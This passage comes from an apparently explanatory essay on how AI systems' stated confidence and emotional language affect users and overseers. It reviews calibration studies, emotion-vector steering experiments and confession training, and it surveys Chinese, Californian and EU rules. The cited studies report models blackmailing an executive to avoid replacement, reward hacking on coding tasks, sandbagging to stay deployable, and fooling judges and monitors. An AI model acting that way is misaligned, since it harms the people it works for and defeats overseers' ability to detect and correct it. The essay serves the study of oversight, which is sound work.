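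| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

(The group without an AI never saw its answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer independently.)

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. The changes with impersonal doubt were smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants' explanations for the doubt suggest why the pronoun might matter. Compared with people who saw impersonal doubt, people who saw first-person doubt more often attributed it to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%) and less often to conflicting information or a hard question (41% against 52%).

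First-person doubt may also have made people more careful about answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% both in the impersonal group and among people whose AI never expressed doubt. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs further testing.

The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so the drop in agreement they caused was a distortion as defined at the start. The drop still helped people, because they had been agreeing 81% of the time with a system that was right half the time. People without the AI did about as well as those who saw first-person doubt. Of the people without the AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those whose AI expressed no doubt.

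### What users think a model knows

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. Models do contain a signal of which answers those are. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so researchers can read off the probability of its chosen answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of people who saw only the model's answer and explanation.

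The comparison measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Using the model's own probabilities | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The explanations failed to convey much of the information in the probabilities. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, which was only 50 to 63%. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so people might overestimate accuracy less on an ordinary mix of questions.

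In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Some explanations were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the level of certainty (9 words). People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, so length can convey confidence even when the wording doesn't. But the long explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements.

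Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probabilities, to estimate the effect of matching the two. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers did not improve. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is most useful to people who have another way to find the right one, as in the medical experiment, where people who doubted the AI could search the internet.

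### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most users never see a model's probabilities, but they can ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts unavailable to the models, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

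The models were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right (0.1²) and 0.81 if it is wrong (0.9²). A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

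Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, at 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score reflects more than well-calibrated confidence.

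A model's calibration on one test is a poor guide to its calibration on another. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's February 2026 results on the exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% correctly, with a calibration error (roughly the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 50 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly, with a calibration error of 46 points, but it was slightly underconfident on every type of question in *ConfidenceBench*. Mistakes in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam may inflate the calibration errors, since an outside check suggested that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

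Later models still differ widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each. The table shows results for two of the models when given only the relevant documents.

| Model | Stated confidence | Number of answers | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
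| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 to 100 | 123 | 98.5 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90 to 100 | 97 | 94.5 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80 to 89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, so its confidence barely helped users find the wrong ones. Fable 5 stated lower confidence in some answers, and those were wrong more often. The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller than 16 points.

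A model that is well calibrated when asked for its confidence may still word its claims unreliably in ordinary conversation. While helping Sánchez prepare the paper, Fable 5 presented accurate tables alongside three false claims about the study, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez found the errors by checking the original documents.

The same problem affects the long working that reasoning models write before they answer, which users often take as a sign of careful thought. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rate how decisive this working sounded, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model scored 0.83 on contest mathematics, where it got 63% of the answers right, and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right. Its decisiveness fell far less than its accuracy. A solution with a wrong final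 answer can still contain many correct steps, so the two numbers need not match exactly. But the wording also did not reliably match the model's internal confidence. Training in reasoning did not solve the problem, and neither did instructions to express doubt faithfully.

Stated confidence can also depend on the role a model is playing. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three older models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated more confidence as experts but were about equally accurate in both roles. A company that tells its chatbot to act as an experienced doctor may make it sound more confident without making its medical answers more accurate.

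### What hedging costs

Hedging can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Kim and colleagues compared how often people answered correctly after hedged and unhedged answers from the same AI:

| Type of doubt | AI was right: no hedge → hedge | AI was wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

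A first-person hedge cost 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. If these figures held for a system that is right a fraction *a* of the time, hedging would break even when the expected loss equals the expected gain:

3.0 × *a* = 8.4 × (1 − *a*), so *a* ≈ 0.74

Hedging would then help only on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 57%, because it lowered users' accuracy more when the AI was right. The experiment's AI was right half the time, which is below both thresholds, so even random hedges improved users' accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate if it hedged every answer.

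A model could help users by hedging only its least reliable answers. In a test with financial documents, Fable 5 was right 65% of the time when it stated 80 to 89% confidence, so a first-person hedge on those answers would probably have helped. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 95% of the time, and a hedge would have done more harm than good. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would have given no basis for choosing which answers to hedge.

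These thresholds are rough. They come from small differences in an exploratory analysis, and on questions the AI got right, people who never saw it express doubt were no more accurate than people who did. The thresholds also give every mistake equal weight. If wrongly trusting an answer could harm a patient, and wrongly doubting one means only a few minutes of searching, hedging is worthwhile at much higher levels of accuracy.

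Developers can sometimes improve calibration with a simple change to the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, separately from asking it to answer them. On expert-level chemistry, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 48.5 percentage points to 16.1. But users can't tell from an estimate for ten questions which answer to doubt.

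Wording that works in one language may also fail in another. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging in Japanese protected them less than one might expect. Expressing uncertainty can even increase trust, perhaps because it makes a system seem honest. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a medium level of uncertainty did so.

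Companies also have a commercial reason not to make their models hedge. Doubt expressed in the first person improved people's accuracy the most, but it made them less willing to use the system again. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may already favour overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer long and detailed ones.

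## Whether a model's display tells an overseer anything

A user can check a model's stated confidence by comparing it with how often the model is right. Emotional language such as frustration or regret is harder to check because nobody has correct answers to compare it with. Still, if an agent writes that it is desperate to get its code to pass a test, its supervisor has to decide whether to look more closely at the code.

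As with an apology, the words are useful evidence only if agents write them more often in some circumstances than in others. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of its tasks, and its text shows distress in 20% of the runs where it cheats and in 5% of the honest ones:

P(cheated | distress) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.31

P(cheated | no distress) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

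With these invented rates, distress triples the probability of cheating, so it is well worth investigating. A calm tone offers little reassurance because it lowers the probability only from 10% to 9%, and four fifths of the cheating happens in calm runs.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for a link between emotion and misbehaviour inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that correspond to emotions.

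The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, and was told not to use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text. They call the resulting direction in the activations for each emotion an emotion vector.

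The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that a dose of Tylenol had ended their pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active.

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, but *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a related test on six language models. The test used clinical descriptions of emotional situations that contained no emotion words. The models' activations still showed whether a passage was emotional, but identifying the particular emotion depended partly on keywords.

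An emotion vector mostly tracks whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story, so it is not a record of the model's mood. The researchers also looked for a pattern that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, and found nothing convincing. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour like those of a person with the emotion, and stress that these do not imply that the model feels anything.

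### Misbehaviour with and without visible emotion

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations or subtracted them while it worked, a method called steering.

In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. In another, it had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than any legitimate method could. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could pass with a shortcut formula that might give wrong totals for other lists. Passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

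| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Because steering is an artificial intervention, these results show that the representations can cause misbehaviour, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The blackmail test also used an earlier version of the model, because the released version detected the test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

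The emotion was sometimes visible in the model's text. In the blackmail test, steering towards "desperate" made the model's written reasoning frantic, with remarks about being destroyed within minutes. On the list task, the same steering made the model cheat without any clear sign of emotion in its text. Steering away from "calm" also made it cheat, but its text included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and an explicit question about whether it was supposed to cheat. The two steered models cheated equally often, but an overseer who went by tone would have suspected only the second.

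Treating every visible negative emotion as a warning would also sometimes mislead an overseer. Steering the model towards "sad" reduced blackmail, while steering it away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then sounded confident and expressed few moral doubts. An automatic monitor that read activations would therefore have to tell desperation from sadness, which *Whether, Not Which* suggests is harder than detecting emotion in general.

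Asking the model how it feels does not solve the problem. The researchers had it complete a reply beginning "I feel" while they steered it toward different emotions. When steered toward "desperate", it wrote that it was "functional and responsive right now", and when steered toward "angry", it wrote that it was functioning properly and ready to help. Steering made the matching emotion words more likely, but the full replies reflected the emotion only weakly and often expressed doubt about whether the model feels anything.

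Affectionate language was more informative. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from it made the model harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When steered towards "loving", it encouraged the belief, praised the user's "extraordinary intuition" and ended with a yellow heart. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer. Unusual tenderness towards a strange claim is therefore a reason to check the answer.

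### A report rewarded only for honesty

Overseers could also train a model to tell them directly what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a request.
2. A message from the developer asks it for a confession.
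3. The model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, stated or implied. It assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
4. A second model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. The score rewards the confession alone. It has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it.

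According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time and kept it separate from training on the tasks themselves.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the sentences were not those lengths. In its confession, the model listed the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow.

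A confession, like an apology, acknowledges what the model did and which instruction it broke. It need not express regret or promise to do better, and the reward does not depend on whether it makes a customer feel better. It also covers every instruction, including those the model followed. An apology usually appears only after the model or the user has noticed a problem, so an overseer can learn little from the lack of one. If the shop owner's agent had to write a confession after every job, she could look for the line about preserving her orders even when the agent's main message was cheerful.

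On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the miss rate among violations is higher. It depends on how often the model misbehaved:

| Share of cases with a violation (hypothetical) | Violations missed | Violations confessed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 91.2% |
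| 20% | 22% | 78% |

OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or when the model had not detected its mistake and so could not confess it.

### Why a model might confess

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Researchers tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, so the judge became worse at spotting bad answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

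Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the effort involved. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem, but it can easily admit to a trick, and the judge can easily check an admission that points to the evidence. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, but the judge would accept an honest confession 90% of the time, the model would get more reward on average by confessing.

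The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to find and hard to explain. If the judge would accept a false denial 99% of the time but understand an honest account only 95% of the time, denial earns more reward. A model could also admit to several small faults and leave out the serious one. The risk is greatest when overseers can't easily find the fault themselves, which is also when they most need the confession.

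A later test shows a milder version of this problem. After confession training, models were generally more likely to admit that bad behaviour had made them fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, where confessions seemed to get worse. In this test, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Like the driving assistant's bare apology, such a confession could lead a reader to mistake a deliberate choice for an error.

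Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They gave a monitor one or both and measured how well it detected certain properties of the model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which a list of broken rules is not designed to reveal. Confessions follow a fixed form and may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, but they also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

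### Trained and untrained admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then gave it a secret harmful objective alongside an ordinary task and questioned it afterwards. Questioning detected the secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.) Without this training, the model lied when questioned, and the score was 0. The researchers had written the secret objectives into the model's instructions, so they may be easier for a model to report than a tendency it picked up in training.

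Training a model to confess can also change how it behaves the rest of the time, because it changes the same parameters that produce the model's answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training the honest reporting into an adapter instead, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch on only for the report, so that the training can't affect the model's ordinary work.

Models without such training are unreliable about their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in a described situation with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them about AI assistants in general produced somewhat better predictions (0.16). This result does not contradict OpenAI's, because the study tested predictions, while a confession describes an answer the model has just written. But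 it suggests that an overseer should give little weight to a model's unprompted assurance that it would never cheat.

Ordinary text written during a task can be more revealing. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two automatic judges agreed that an agent had cheated. In 291 of them (43%), the agent's own text identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. The text contained a specific clue in 404 runs (59%), including those in which the agent questioned whether its method was valid. An overseer who noticed only the satisfied tone would have missed many of these clues. In the other 41% of runs, even a careful reader would have needed other evidence, such as the agent's code, to detect the cheating.

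### The case for removing emotional language

People trust machines and excuse them from blame for reasons unrelated to how well the machines perform, so some would train models not to display emotion at all. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) provides the best evidence that this can work.

Researchers gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma models replied with abject apologies and statements that they were giving up, and sometimes with capital letters and rows of sad faces. After eight rounds, over 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model had reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

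All the models faced the same questions, so differences in their distress reflect how companies trained them more than how badly the work is going. Early versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, from before their developers trained them to act as assistants, expressed similar amounts of distress. That training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the work is going better for a calm Qwen than for a frantic Gemma. Changes within one model are more informative, since Gemma's average distress score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth, but an overseer could count the failed attempts instead.

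The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, rewarding the calm reply in each pair over the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on other kinds of questions, and Gemma lost no ability in mathematics, science or reasoning.

This training could have taught Gemma merely to hide its frustration, so Soligo and colleagues checked whether the model's internal processing had changed too. Training only the later layers, which are closer to the choice of words, did not work well, while training a few middle layers worked nearly as well as training all the layers. A measure of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. These results suggest that the training changed more than the model's wording. The change was incomplete, though, since 38% of the model's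 continuations were still highly frustrated when the researchers started it off with part of an extremely distressed reply.

### The case for keeping it

Sofroniew and colleagues worry that penalising emotional expression could leave the underlying representations in place and teach a model to conceal them. This concealment might then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They did not test this prediction by training a model this way.

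Their closest evidence concerns emotion deflection. They generated dialogues in which a speaker had a reason for one emotion but showed another, such as an employee who is desperate after losing a promotion but calmly praises the winner. The vectors derived from these dialogues were active when Claude answered insults politely and when it wrote a blackmail email in a measured, professional tone. Steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, so they probably represent the act of not showing an emotion rather than suppressed anger. Claude evidently represents composure that hides an implied emotion, but the experiment does not show that training for calm would strengthen this representation.

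Soligo and colleagues share the worry, despite their own result. They suggest that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't manage its display strategically, which a more capable model might learn to do. They particularly caution against training a model's written reasoning to be unemotional, because overseers use that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Developers who punish what a model confesses run a similar risk, because they favour models that stop confessing as well as models that stop misbehaving.

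*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looks for hidden tendencies by training Gemma, Qwen and OLMo on distressed replies while letting only some of an adapter's parameters change. Gemma's replies became as distressed with 15 to 25% of the parameters as with all of them, while Qwen and OLMo needed more to reach the level they showed with all of them. This is some evidence that the two calmer models don't have a hidden tendency as strong as Gemma's. Running the same test on the calm-trained Gemma would help show whether its tendency was gone or only dormant.

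Neither side has yet shown how training a model to sound calm affects misconduct. Soligo and colleagues measured emotion and ability, but not cheating. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to sound calm, giving it and the original the same impossible coding tasks, and comparing how often they cheat and how active their "desperate" vectors are. If the calm copy cheated less and its vector was less active, the training would have removed a cause of misconduct along with the display. If it cheated as often as the original, the training would only have removed a warning sign for overseers.

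Developers could change what users see before the result is known. A separate program could remove emotional wording from replies before users read them, so developers would not have to train the model to write differently. Overseers would keep the original text. They could also monitor the model's activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, and call in a person when the "desperate" vector is unusually active. The shop owner would see only the edited reply, so it would have to keep facts such as "I have failed this test four times and am about to try a shortcut", which give her a better reason to step in than "I'm desperate" does.

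## Rules and design choices for emotional display

Some governments and developers limit how AI systems may display emotion, mostly in companionship products. China has the most detailed rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-like Interaction Services. Five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese.

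### China's rules for AI companions

The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research that do not involve such interaction. They would therefore apply to a companion app, but probably not to the shop owner's agent, even if it wrote her a remorseful apology.

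| Subject | What providers must do |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Warn users about excessive dependence, and never aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them addicted |
| Emotional manipulation | Not use it to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests |
| Reminders | Make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, repeat this prominently if the user seems too dependent, and mention the time after every two hours of continuous use |
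| Leaving | Stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not obstruct this by carrying on the conversation |
| Crises | Comfort users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help; if life is at risk or a serious financial loss occurs, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

The measures require a comforting manner in a crisis and forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but under the full text of the measures, the reminder applies to everyone.

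An earlier draft, which the Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published for comment in December 2025, required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final measures still require the company to intervene but let it choose how.

The rule against flattery is hard to interpret. According to the wording reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and harm their real relationships. If a company must do all of these to break the rule, a chatbot that always takes the user's side without creating dependence would comply. But Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, long before dependence could develop, made people less willing to repair a relationship.

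The rule on leaving is more precise. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested often answered a goodbye with an attempt to keep the user there, which is close to what the measures forbid. However, the rule covers requests made through on-screen controls, voice commands or keywords, and "I should go to bed" may not count as one. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), a commentary in Legal Daily (法治日报), Cui Jingzi argues that a service should stop as soon as a user expresses a wish to end the interaction, without applying emotional pressure. Cui also thinks the rules need more detail on protecting users' rights, including remedies after a service has harmed someone.

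### Effects of the Chinese measures

The largest companies reacted by removing user-built characters. Doubao and Qwen, China's two most popular AI apps, closed theirs around 15 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that users had about ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The mourning resembled the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o.

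Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said companies withdrew the characters mainly because of the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks (宋 and 温, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*, 2026). Nobody has defined how much emotion makes an interaction "emotional", so companies found it safer to withdraw the characters altogether. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University said that long-term memory and an assigned role create continuing emotional interaction (科技日报, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026). Many work assistants now have both, so the boundary of "emotional" interaction may become harder to draw.

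It is too early to tell whether the measures reduce dependence. Companies must assess the safety of a service at launch and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, but Just Security notes that dependence is not a separate category in the assessment. Users may also move to smaller apps that have been slower to comply. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For an app such as Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, an order to suspend the service is a much greater threat.

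The measures make companies responsible for the safety of their services but contain nothing about chatbots that accept blame. Xue expects the provider to bear most of the responsibility when something goes wrong. Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, argues in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that none of the parties who may be liable for a companion robot, from its manufacturer to its user, should be able to dilute their responsibility by pointing to the machine's "autonomous behaviour". Both views are legal scholars' opinions, not rules in the measures.

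### California and the European Union

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have procedures to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The law has no general ban on emotional manipulation, and it excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It lets injured users sue the operator, so a company remains financially responsible even if its chatbot has apologised.

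Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 go further for minors. According to Just Security, they cover specific manipulative tactics, including messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. For adults, no American state has a law comparable to China's ban on inducing dependence.

The EU AI Act deals with reliance more directly in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to override the system and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for most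 high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act has also banned some manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only those likely to cause significant harm. An apology that makes a customer slightly too forgiving probably would not be banned. The Act's specific rules on emotion cover systems that detect people's emotions, not systems that display emotion.

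| Rule | Blame | Reliance | Disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Companies responsible for safety | Bans on inducing dependence and manipulating decisions | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users can sue | Break reminders for known minors | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not covered | Overseers able to guard against automation bias | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

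Telling people that a system is an AI is unlikely, on its own, to stop its emotional displays from distorting their judgment. Even when people believed they were dealing with an AI, they felt sorry for a chatbot that blamed its dusty workplace, and sycophantic replies swayed them. Warning overseers about automation bias might work better because it concerns their own behaviour, but none of the experiments described so far tested such a warning.

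### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Rules on AI companions mostly don't cover work assistants and coding agents, so developers' own policies matter more for those systems. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for Claude in its constitution.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in a June 2025 essay on relationships between people and AI that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm without appearing to have an inner life. It could apologise for a mistake or say it was doing well, out of ordinary politeness. Jang thought that giving it a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself would encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence. This approach would clearly rule out a plea like the one Nao made.

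The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users, pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows more emotional expression. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable contexts and not systematically hide them, but also to often show the restraint of a good professional. Anthropic also wants Claude to own its mistakes and try to learn from them without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. The Replit agent's harsh judgment of itself would fit poorly with this guidance.

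The constitution also permits Claude to appeal to a person's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to the test for distortion. But a user can't easily check whether "I feel terrible about this" is accurate, and in a study of Claude's emotion vectors, its reports of its feelings only weakly matched the vectors.

The constitution calls for a model to take responsibility for its mistakes, but the model can't commit its company to a remedy. These documents also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. Both companies oppose sycophancy, but *FIGS* found that it persisted in both companies' models.

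### An incident report separate from the apology

One way to keep an agent's regret from affecting judgments of blame is to separate the facts of a failure from any apology. The framework of Harland and colleagues helps to separate them by describing an apology through five elements: the offender, the recipient, the offence, their interaction, and the outcome. The outcome can be affective (comforting the recipient), regulatory (reaffirming a standard of conduct) or informative (explaining what happened and what to expect). An incident report would provide the informative part without an apology.

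The framework's twelve components of an apology can be sorted in the same way:

| Component | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Affirmation of what went wrong and its effects; explanation | Incident report, from the system's records |
| Responsibility; promise of reform; offer of repair | Incident report, from the company |
| A word such as "sorry"; regret; moral admission; request for forgiveness; emotional engagement | Separate apology, if there is one |
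| Dialogue with the person affected | A member of the company's staff |
| Demonstration that the promises were kept | Later check by the user or an auditor |

This departs from the framework, which treats giving information as a function of an apology. Harland and colleagues also acknowledge finding no precise definition of regret, because researchers confuse it with saying sorry, accepting responsibility or asking for forgiveness. Experiments on "regret" may therefore have tested different things, which is another reason to keep expressions of regret separate from the facts.

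After the deletion in the shop, the report might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened? | At 14:02 the agent ran a command that deleted duplicate customers and every order linked to them. |
| What was affected? | Four months of orders. Customer addresses are intact. |
| What is known of the cause? | The agent did not test the command on a copy. Nobody has yet established why. |
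| Who is responsible? | The company set the agent's permissions and is investigating. The owner managed the backups. A named employee will reply by noon tomorrow. |

The company should give the last answer, because an agent could shift the blame to itself or to the user. This answer states who controlled what. In Malle and colleagues' theory, people need that information to judge obligation and capacity. The answer does not determine who must pay. The agent must be allowed to leave the third answer incomplete. Replit's agent, for example, should have written "unknown" about whether the data could be recovered.

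Harland and colleagues argue that to apologise, a system must be able to attribute fault, explain the cause, and adapt its future behaviour. To apologise without a prompt, it must also detect the failure. An incident report requires less of a system than a real apology does, because a system that can't change its future behaviour can still list what it deleted.

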